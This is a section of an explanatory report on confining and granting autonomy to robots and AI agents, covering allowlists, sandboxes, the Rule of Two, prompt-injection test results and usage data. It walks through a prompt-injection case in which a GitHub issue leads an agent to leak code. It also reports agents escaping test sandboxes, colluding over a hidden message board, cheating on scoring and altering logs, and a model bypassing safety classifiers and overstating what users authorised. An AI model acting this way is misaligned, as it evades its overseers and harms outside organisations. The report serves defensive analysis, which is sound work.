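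### Leaving the enclosure

Warehouse companies have already moved some mobile robots out from behind fences. Amazon's older shelf-carrying robots run on fenced floors, and employees who go in wear a vest that signals the robots to slow down or avoid them. People are hard to recognise in every posture, but the robots can't easily mistake the vest's radio signal for anything else. The vest doesn't protect visitors who aren't wearing one. Amazon's newer Proteus robot moves carts through areas where people walk.

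*Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes an earlier proposal by other researchers to surround each robot with safety fields of different danger levels that move with it. The United States has had a standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, since December 2020, according to *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025). A wheeled robot with an arm still doesn't fit a single category, because ISO 10218 covers the arm but not the hazards of driving it around.

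Humanoid robots are harder to let out of fenced areas, mainly because they can be dangerous when they lose power rather than because of what they might meet. When an ordinary robot arm loses power, its brakes hold it still. A walking humanoid falls over, perhaps onto a person nearby. Ding and colleagues call this the *fail-passive gap*, because the usual safety standards assume a machine is safe once its power is off.

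Ding and colleagues built a test cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres, in which a humanoid carried a small cube between two workstations. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell and a light curtain guarded the open side. If anyone crossed the curtain, the controller sent the robot a command to stop and keep its balance, and an operator had to confirm before it could restart. Engineers can use existing standards to calculate the reliability of everything up to that command. The robot's response depends on balancing software running on an ordinary computer, for which there is no accepted failure rate. The researchers also gave the robot its own obstacle sensor but left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

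For a humanoid, the separation formula would need a new margin at least as long as the robot is tall. Slowing down would not remove this margin, because a humanoid can fall while standing still. The robot's fallback would remain uncertified even in a perfectly closed scene, so proving that a warehouse contains few surprises would not be enough to let a humanoid work among people.

As of August 2026, there was no standard specifically for industrial humanoids, though an ISO group has been drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Agility Robotics' Digit, one of the first humanoids to do paid warehouse work, initially worked in areas that people stayed out of. Keeping people at a distance is the sensible default until there is an agreed way to show that a humanoid can stop safely.

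According to Fabrico, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, explicitly addresses autonomous mobile machines. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or be able to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby that could create a risk. The second option doesn't require anyone to list the obstacles, but the machine must still detect them, and an oxygen hose lying flat on a carpet is harder to detect than a wall.

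Under the regulation, control systems whose behaviour continues to evolve must also not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, so a robot can't extend its own permission by learning. Safety systems with self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour will need assessment by an outside body. These rules restrict what the robot does more than what it may encounter, and manufacturers can check compliance without predicting every situation the robot will face.

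### Limiting harm instead of surprises

Force and speed limits are the part of industrial practice that transfers best to open scenes. A light, slow arm that can't press hard enough to injure anyone doesn't have to distinguish a worker from a visitor. The limits reduce the harm from a whole class of mistakes, including mistakes about things the designers never thought of. This is a strong argument against a strict openness gate, and it makes the severity of possible harm a serious alternative to openness as a ground for granting autonomy.

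But these limits cover only harm from contact. A household robot could meet every force limit in ISO 10218 and still pull the hose out of an oxygen machine, since that probably takes much less than the 140 newtons allowed on a clamped hand. It could also leave open a gate that a toddler could get through, or put a hot pan on a plastic lid. Force limits and collision detection would make the robot that tidied unfamiliar homes safer, but neither would identify the objects it must leave alone.

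A regulator could therefore allow force-limited robots to do jobs such as carrying laundry in open scenes, as long as contact is the only way they are likely to cause serious harm. For a robot that cooks, handles medicines or moves equipment in a sickroom, the types of things it might encounter still matter. Its makers should have to test it among objects they did not choose, even if its force is limited.

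## How software agents are limited on the internet

The internet is an open scene, but the makers of software agents can block access to most of it. They often give an agent an *allowlist* of the sites, tools or addresses it can reach without approval. An allowlist controls where the agent can send information much better than it controls what the agent reads, because many sites that agents need contain material written by strangers.

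Text from strangers is dangerous because it can contain a *prompt injection*, which is text that makes an agent reading it follow someone else's instructions. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as text in the same input, so it may obey a command hidden in the page. Prompt injection can therefore change the agent's task, unlike a physical problem such as a crushed box jamming a robot arm.

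### Closed sites with open content

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run on a user's computer or in an isolated workspace on OpenAI's servers. The server version handles each task in two stages, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. First, a setup script with full internet access downloads the software the project needs. Then the agent starts work, with its own internet access off by default. Any passwords or keys the setup needed are removed before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In June 2025, OpenAI added an option to turn the agent's access on. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned at the time of "complex tradeoffs" in a post quoted in *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025).

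A user who turns on internet access can start with an empty allowlist, choose a preset list called "Common dependencies", or allow every site. The user can also limit the agent to three types of request. GET fetches a page, HEAD fetches only information about the page, and OPTIONS returns the types of request a site accepts. This limit blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, the usual ways to send, change or remove data.

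The preset list had 71 domains in May 2026, including debian.org and ubuntu.com, which distribute operating systems, and pypi.org, which distributes Python software. The list is short enough to read in a minute, so the set of sites is closed.

The content on those sites is still open. The list includes github.com, a code-sharing site where strangers can file bug reports, called issues, on most public projects, and npmjs.com, where anyone with an account can publish JavaScript software for others to install. An honest bug report and a dishonest one that conceals a command are both GitHub issues, but an agent should act on the first and ignore the command in the second. They are therefore different types of entity under the earlier principle that entities of one type call for the same treatment, and nobody can list all the commands a stranger might write.

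OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue. The person who filed the issue writes that a script causes an error, and asks the reader to run it and report the output. If Codex runs the script, it leaks the user's work by sending a record of the project's latest change to another site, httpbin.org, in a POST request.

Either the preset site list or the limit on request types would block the leak, because httpbin.org isn't on the list and POST isn't allowed. The attacker's text would still reach the agent, since github.com is on the list. A cleverer attacker might have the agent post the stolen material on GitHub, using an access key supplied in the issue. The site list wouldn't stop that, but the ban on POST should. The two restrictions therefore give much stronger protection together than separately.

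Neither restriction protects the agent's work. An injected command could lead Codex to install a malicious package from npm or write a security hole into the user's program, and the harm would spread beyond the workspace once the user accepted the code. OpenAI advises users to review the agent's output and its log of actions. This is good advice, but reviewing takes up some of the time the agent saved.

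A developer can make the content somewhat less open by allowing only part of a site. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes this option for automated jobs that use AI agents to work on software projects. By default, these agents can reach only basic infrastructure, such as security certificates and sources of standard software. Developers can add named groups of sites, such as those that Python programmers use, and block particular sites within a group. They can also restrict the agent to web addresses under one organisation's name on GitHub if they turn on a filter that inspects encrypted traffic. This excludes millions of unrelated projects, though strangers may still be able to comment on the projects that remain. GitHub also puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall by default to reduce the risk of leaks.

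When Codex runs on a user's own computer, it searches a stored index of web pages by default instead of fetching live ones. This prevents an attacker from tailoring a page to a particular visitor, and looking up a page sends nothing to its owner. But someone may have hidden a command in a page before OpenAI stored it, so OpenAI tells users to treat these results as untrusted too.

### Approval for unfamiliar sites

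When OpenAI's own employees use Codex, it can contact expected sites freely, needs approval for unfamiliar domains, and can't contact blocked sites such as pastebin.com, where people post text for others to read (OpenAI, 2026). Administrators set these rules, and employees can't override them.

Here a new domain triggers a check, as in the mildest version of an openness rule. Software can recognise a new domain far more easily than a new object in a photograph, because it only has to compare an address with a list. The check only detects new addresses, so a new kind of trick on a familiar site won't trigger it.

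The company's logs record how often the network rules block a connection or prompt for approval. An operator could use similar logs to estimate the missing mass of sites, which is the probability that the agent's next connection will be to a domain it hasn't reached before. If an agent made 10,000 connections and 40 domains appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate would be 0.4%. At 500 connections a day, the agent would reach about two new domains a day, few enough for a person to reasonably check. The estimate would help the operator plan for approvals, but it wouldn't help stop attackers.

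The approver may also be another program. In an optional mode, OpenAI passes requests to a reviewing agent, which checks them for leaks, destructive actions, lasting damage to security and attempts to find passwords. The reviewer can approve low- and medium-risk actions, approves high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Automatic review saves people from approving hundreds of routine requests, but it increases the agent's autonomy. A company that switches to it should have to justify the change even if its list of sites stays the same.

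### A new list for each task

A fixed list of sites doesn't suit an agent in a web browser, which may have to order groceries one hour and compare flights the next. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Chrome can make a new list for each task. Google calls these lists *Agent Origin Sets*. An origin is roughly the address of a site, and browsers already use origins to stop one site from reading another's data. An agent that works across several sites where its user is logged in could still move data between them.

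Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a grocer's shopping cart, while the user's bank is open in another tab. The full design works like this:

1. The model that plans the task proposes the sites it needs.
2. A separate *gating function* decides which of them are relevant. It has no access to the content of web pages, so a command hidden in a page can't reach it directly.
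3. The recipe site becomes *read-only*, meaning that the agent can read it but can't click or type there. The grocer's site becomes *read-writable*, so the agent can do both. The bank is in neither set.
4. Chrome hides everything else from the agent, including advertisements that other sites have placed inside the recipe page.
5. If the agent needs another site, or a page tries to send it to one, a similar check has to approve the site first. Chrome also restricts any web address the model composes to known, public addresses, because an address can carry private information.

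Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks a short description of each proposed action and vetoes the action if it doesn't serve the user's request. Chrome also requires the user's confirmation before the agent signs in with a saved password or visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites. Before making a purchase, sending a message or taking another consequential action, the agent tries to get the user's permission or has the user complete the step.

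Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. This limited where the agent could click and type but did not yet limit what it could read, and injected commands get in through reading. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, repeated in August that Chrome confines agents to sites relevant to the task, but did not mention whether it now tracks the read-only set.

Even with the full design, the agent could encounter a command hidden in the recipe, since it has to read the recipe. An agent following that command couldn't reach the bank, but it could try to fill the cart with expensive wine. The critic and the confirmation before payment would then be the main protection.

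Fitting the list to the task is a good idea, but it works best when the task is specific. "Buy these twelve ingredients" rules out nearly every site, while "find my sister a nice present" rules out very few, so the gating function has little basis for excluding sites.

### Anthropic's sandbox and browser permissions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can work with more autonomy when its access is limited. It has an optional *sandbox*, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands the agent runs. By default, commands inside the sandbox can write only to the project's folder and a few others. The first time a command needs a new domain, the user has to approve access or, in automatic mode, a classifier reviews the request. In return, the agent can run most commands inside the sandbox without asking.

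The sandbox was still off by default in October 2026, and it covers only those commands. The agent's tools for fetching and searching web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules. If a developer allows commands to contact only three domains, the agent can still read pages from other domains if those rules allow it. The filter restricts which domains a command can contact but, as Anthropic noted in 2025, does not otherwise inspect the traffic.

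If the sandbox can't start, for example because some software is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. By contrast, a broken wire in a factory's light curtain stops the robot. Stopping would be the better default wherever an agent is granted autonomy because it is confined.

For its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, Anthropic relies more on permissions for individual sites and actions. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, the user approves each action or allows all actions on a given site. In automatic mode, the default in the main version of the side panel, software reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. The third mode has no automatic checks on the agent's actions. Companies can also set allowlists and blocklists for their staff.

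Some limits apply in every mode. The agent needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information into a website, and it is not allowed to make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files. Banning an action is attractive in an open scene because the ban covers sites that nobody thought of. But a browser agent mostly clicks and types, and a click on "Continue" might place an order or dismiss a cookie notice, so enforcing the ban requires understanding the page. Enforcing Codex's ban on POST requires checking only the request type.

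Anthropic blocks some categories of site too, including adult content and known pirated content, and Claude asks permission before using financial sites. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* says the company has probably missed some sites in these categories and invites people to report them. A blocklist on the open internet will always have gaps. The same guide advises users to avoid unfamiliar sites and sites with content from unknown users. Following that advice strictly would rule out shoppers' reviews, most forums and much of GitHub.

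### Meta's Rule of Two

An agent can do little with a malicious command if it has no secrets and no way to act on the outside world. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule about combinations. Within one session, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of three properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
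- [C] It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have human approval for its actions or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

An email assistant might read incoming messages, search its user's inbox and send replies. A spam message could then contain instructions to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Restricting any one of these three abilities stops the attack. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work in a test account with nothing private in it, or send new messages only to trusted people or after its user has checked the draft.

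Property A, untrustworthy inputs, is the closest to scene openness. Four of the eight possible combinations of the three properties include it. A strict openness gate would require supervision for all four, while Meta's rule requires it for only one. Under Meta's rule, a research assistant can browse the web unsupervised, for example, if its browser isn't logged in to anything and it has little private information. The rule suits the internet much better than the strict gate because it allows useful work in an open scene when the agent has nothing valuable to leak.

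The rule also clarifies what an allowlist does. In OpenAI's example, the issue is untrustworthy, the code may be private, and the POST request sends the code out. The preset list mostly restricts the third property and leaves the first two unchanged. To remove the first, a developer has to control whose content the agent reads. Meta's example is an internal coding agent that receives only data whose authors pass a filter, and people review material that the filter has wrongly excluded. This comes closer to closing off the agent's content than any list of sites, although a trusted colleague can still paste in a stranger's text.

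An agent's properties may also change partway through a session. It could research a problem on the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens the company's internal files. Communication must then stay off, because a command from the web remains in the agent's memory and could make it send the files out if communication were restored.

Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes, excessive privileges or spam. An agent with properties B and C could delete a company's database through a misunderstanding, without reading anything untrustworthy. The rule is therefore a sensible minimum for preventing one kind of attack, but too weak to be the only condition for autonomy.

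### Two government frameworks

The limits above mostly concern websites and their content. An agent may also deal with other agents, whose owners it doesn't know. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, sort such dealings by the rules that all the agents share:

- Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent, as when a company's agents pass claims from one department to the next.
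- Under *federated governance*, several organisations agree on common rules, for example in an online marketplace.
- In *open environments*, no central authority sets rules, and agents may meet counterparties that nobody can vouch for.

These tiers depend on who governs the agents, not on whether anyone can list what the agents might encounter. In one of the report's examples, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 in a marketplace, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a several-day negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The agent encountered nothing unlisted, and checking its authority again before the deal would have prevented the mistake.

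A company can also enter an open environment without noticing. If it builds a customer service agent to serve people and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now includes an outsider's software. Reid and colleagues caution that companies may wrongly place such a service in the first tier.

An organisation that chooses to operate in an open environment has two options. The first is to "lock down the operating scope" by giving the agent few tools, narrow goals and strict procedures, and having testers pose as counterparties and attack it. For example, a shop's agent might only help customers choose from a catalogue. The scene stays open because anyone can still write anything to the agent, but the agent can do fairly little harm. Force limits on industrial robots work similarly, making many unforeseen encounters harmless.

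The second option is to let agents keep a wide range of actions and build trust through shared infrastructure. An agent would look for counterparties that follow the same voluntary standards, and would verify their identities or reputations before dealing with them. Reid and colleagues call this *polycentric governance* because several independent authorities share the work, and they consider the infrastructure largely immature. An attacker could register many identities and have them vouch for one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

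Tying each identity to a verified person or organisation would make that attack harder. But a verified identity shows only who is responsible for an agent, and a respectable firm's agent may pass on a malicious command it picked up elsewhere. For now, restricting the scope seems safer for anything involving money or private data. Reid and colleagues recommend treating counterparties as untrusted even when the agent uses shared infrastructure.

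Singapore's framework covers an agent's risks more broadly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched it in January 2026, and compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The May edition, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be and five that affect how likely it is. Access to external systems is the only factor on both lists. An agent with this access could leak data or overload someone else's service. An agent that reads the web is also more exposed to prompt injection than one that reads a knowledge base maintained by trusted staff.

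In Singapore's framework, organisations weigh openness alongside the sensitivity of the data, the complexity of the task and whether people can reverse the agent's actions. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs. For instance, a coding assistant with up-to-date documentation may not need to search the web. IMDA prefers limiting an agent's access to tools over giving it written instructions, which it may ignore. It also recommends that people approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work.

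A case study in the framework shows how much autonomy can vary within one scene. Dayos, a software company, scored its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake could be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. It proposes solutions to another 30% for an engineer to approve, and doesn't act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The openness of the company's IT system can't explain these differences, because the same agent receives all the requests.

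IMDA is more cautious about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls and that people control through chat apps. IMDA advises organisations to keep OpenClaw away from financial transactions and sensitive data, divide its work among several agents with narrow roles, and avoid leaving it unsupervised for long periods. The last recommendation directly limits autonomy, whereas Australia's second option would let a similar general-purpose agent keep broad autonomy if trustworthy infrastructure existed.

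### Who writes the list

The schemes differ in what they restrict and who decides:

| Scheme | What the list contains | Who sets it | What the agent may do without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on OpenAI's servers | Sites and request types | The user, with OpenAI's presets | Work offline, or contact listed sites once the user turns access on |
| Codex inside OpenAI | Expected and blocked sites | Administrators | Contact expected sites, and others if an automatic reviewer agrees |
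| Chrome | Sites relevant to the task, plus sensitive sites and actions | Google's software | Act on relevant sites, except for sensitive steps |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Folders and sites | The user or an administrator | Run most commands inside the boundary |
| Claude in Chrome | Sites and actions | The user, administrators and Anthropic | Anything from very little to most actions, depending on the mode |
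| Rule of Two | Three risky properties | The developer | Work that needs no more than two of them |
| Australia: locked-down scope | Tools, actions and goals | The organisation using the agent | Narrow tasks, even with unknown counterparties |
| Australia: shared trust | Counterparties that meet common standards | The participants | A wide range of tasks, within limits on exposure |
| Singapore | Tools, systems and actions needing approval | The organisation using the agent | Actions whose remaining risk the organisation accepts |

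None of these schemes requires an outside authority to approve the list. A robotaxi company in California needs approval before its cars enter a new area, but a Codex user can go from 71 sites to the whole internet by changing a setting. That freedom is reasonable for a hobby project with nothing private in it. A bank or hospital should treat a longer list as a change to the scene and test the agent again, including with hostile text. It should also check who can write on each new site, since adding one public forum may open the scene more than adding fifty sites that only their owners can edit.

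## Attack tests, usage data and incidents with software agents

Software agents have become much better at ignoring commands hidden in the material they read. But in the hardest recent test Anthropic has published, an attacker with 200 tries per scenario succeeded against its newest agents in nearly every scenario. People are also approving fewer of their agents' actions one by one, and in the summer of 2026 several companies' agents turned out to have left environments meant to contain them.

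### How testers measure prompt injection

A tester gives the agent an ordinary job, such as summarising an inbox, and plants a hostile command in something the agent has to read. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the command.

The share of attempts that succeed doesn't show how the successes are spread across scenarios. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds 100 times in total, which is 5% of attempts. All 100 successes might come from one scenario, or ten might come from each. Testers therefore often also report the share of scenarios with at least one success, which would be 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. The scenario figure matters more if an attacker can easily retry, and the attempt figure if a failed attempt is likely to expose the attacker.

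The type of work also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 30 attempts. Attacks apparently succeeded early in some scenarios and never in others.

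Some attack tests use a fixed set of known attacks, while others use an attacker that improves its attacks based on how models respond. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that fixed sets can create "a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar attacks and still fall for new ones.

### Results from late 2026

That card, from September, gives unusually detailed results, but Anthropic announced a successor to the model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

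Gray Swan, a security firm, ran the main independent test, which it developed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. It took 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked against many models, and used them in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from any other company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against prompt injection, while the other models may have had theirs, so the gap is probably real.

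Even a rate this low is a concern for an agent with many users, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At Fable 5.1's exact rate of 0.07% per attempt, the attacker would have about an even chance of hijacking at least one agent if the attempts were independent. But copies of one model tend to respond alike, so the attempts probably wouldn't be independent. In that case, most such emails would hijack no agents, and a few would hijack many at once.

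A model can also score worse when the attacks improve. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's test. By September the figure was 4.8%. The test, as Anthropic reported it, had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then, which probably explains much of the increase.

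The card's other tests are harder or closer to Anthropic's own products. Here are the results for Fable 5.1:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
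| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The safeguards in the first three tests were *probes*, which inspect what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it. The browsing test used Anthropic's "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block the agent's outgoing actions.

Both coding tests used the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded six times as often as the weaker one. The increase was larger for Opus 5, whose attack success rate without probes rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The agent's job and the list of things it could reach were the same in both tests, so any measure of scene openness based on that list would have given the same result for both.

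Anthropic calls this test highly permissive. The attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair reason not to read 56.87% as a forecast. But anyone can subscribe to a popular agent and practise on it in private, so some real attackers may be well prepared.

Much of Fable 5.1's weakness came from another safeguard, a classifier meant to prevent misuse by passing requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to the older model. Every successful attack was among these, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If those 2,826 requests were typical, the rule of three would put Fable 5.1's own rate of successful attacks below about 0.1%, but the classifier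 selected them, and they may have been easier to handle. A company should therefore test the whole system it gives users, since a model that does well alone may do badly as part of a product.

The perfect browsing score also has limits, because the testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode. Even for attacks of this kind, having no failures in 110 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.7% in similar ones.

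Later models seem to have improved further. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model resists prompt injection better than Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model did as well or better on every injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

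Most of these numbers come from one company because its competitors have published much less. In spring 2026, a VentureBeat comparison found that OpenAI had released only one score, which covered known attacks through its agent's connections to other services, and that Google had released no injection results. A regulator who wanted to make autonomy depend on attack resistance would first have to require comparable tests.

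### Browsers and the separation between sites

An ordinary browser keeps sites apart with a rule called the *same-origin policy*. A built-in agent may weaken this rule because the agent can look at pages from several sites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. In several of them, the separation between sites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They demonstrated a complete theft of data from another site in one browser, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the conditions for a similar attack if an injection succeeded. Some agents could also read text that users had typed into masked fields, such as passwords.

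The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security but could do less. They received only limited information about a page, in a fixed format, while most of the riskier agents used the browser much as a person would. The researchers warned users especially about Claude for Chrome, because it has more control over pages than the others.

These results describe versions from early 2026, and the makers have had time to change them. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full prompt-injection attack. That response seems too relaxed, because the same-origin policy works whatever a page contains, while an agent's resistance to prompt injection is probabilistic and varies with the attacker's skill. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, described earlier, are an attempt to restore a firm boundary. A browser maker should have to show that such a boundary holds even after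 the agent has obeyed a hostile command.

### How much people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much freedom agents have in ordinary use, which the attack tests can't show. It used records from late 2025 and early 2026, covering Claude Code and about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

New Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval of each step with active monitoring.

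The reasons for the interruptions make that conclusion less reassuring. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People were mostly trying to get the work done. Those interruptions are useful, but they don't show that the same people would notice a hidden command taking effect in the middle of a long turn. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, but by January the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 a few months earlier. A supervisor who rarely has to act may stop watching, as in the Uber crash.

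The agent often stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These stops are valuable oversight when the agent is unsure what to do, but they are much less useful against prompt injection, because an agent that mistakes an attacker's command for part of its job has no reason to ask.

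Customers' agents worked in more varied settings, although software engineering made up nearly half of their actions. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, probably in part because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Claude made all these classifications and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with a person involved are likely to be lower.

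Anthropic also had Claude score each action's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine monitoring of computer systems scored 1.1 and 8.0. Few kinds of action scored high on both. Customers may be giving agents less freedom when more could go wrong, but Anthropic did not score openness, so the results can't show whether customers are also more careful with agents that read strangers' text.

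These figures are already dated. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action unless the user changed the settings, but by September 2026 auto mode had become the default. A user who never opens the settings now gives the agent more autonomy than in February. A follow-up by Anthropic, covering about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, found that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

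Sandboxing also reduces how often people have to approve or refuse an agent's actions. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its sandbox cut permission requests by 84% when its own staff used Claude Code. With fewer requests, people would probably read each one more carefully. But the figure comes from one company's own engineers and doesn't measure accidents. Fewer requests make an agent safer only if the sandbox blocks whatever a careful person would have refused.

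Based on its usage data, Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval for every action, because this would cause friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits." The company sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The advice is probably right for coding, where people can test and reverse most of the work, but the case is weaker for the small share of actions that nobody can undo.

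### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Three investigators, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the third investigator, adds in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents had found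 a way to cheat on the whole test. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheating, and even tried to alter logs.

Early reports, such as one in The Decoder, described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Either way, they were pursuing their assigned task in a way nobody had approved.

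Companies other than OpenAI were also affected. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and entered an outside organisation's real systems without authorisation. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and has called for companies to log such cases systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

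A failure rate can't be calculated from these incidents, because nobody has published how many agents ran under similar conditions without getting out. The Hugging Face agents and Anthropic's three were also taking hacking tests, so they had the skills to get past a barrier and a reason to try. An agent that books restaurants may never probe its sandbox. But the incidents show that capable agents can get out of environments that competent engineers thought were isolated.

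Anthropic monitored its own staff's everyday use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. It did these things to finish the user's task, and together they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At that rate, an organisation that collected 100,000 responses a day could still see up to ten cases daily, plus any that the monitoring missed.

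Outside testers also caught Fable 5.1 reading files beyond its sandbox, then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but acknowledged that its own evaluations had missed it. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. That is encouraging, but better model behavior does not replace a stronger sandbox.

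### When the scene does not stay closed

A strict openness gate would have let the Hugging Face agents work unsupervised, because each was nominally in a closed scene. The gate would have failed because the agents could change the scene. A robot arm might be strong enough to break its fence, but it does not look for weak points, and its maker can state its maximum force on a data sheet. A software agent's ability to find flaws is much harder to state in advance, and that ability can increase with every new model while the sandbox stays the same.

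Whether a scene is closed therefore depends on the agent inside it, and a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. For example, an allowlist may contain an agent that follows links but not one that can discover an unknown flaw in the software enforcing the list. A company that relies on confinement should retest the barrier with each new model by letting the model try to escape where escaping would do no harm. It should also keep its monitoring out of the agent's reach, since the Hugging Face agents tried to tamper with logs.

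The message board made the scene more open in another way. Someone listing everything in one sandbox would have had no reason to include advice from a thousand other agents, yet that advice became one of the most important things each agent encountered. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this. Large teams of agents need to be tested together, with a check for unintended communication channels between them.

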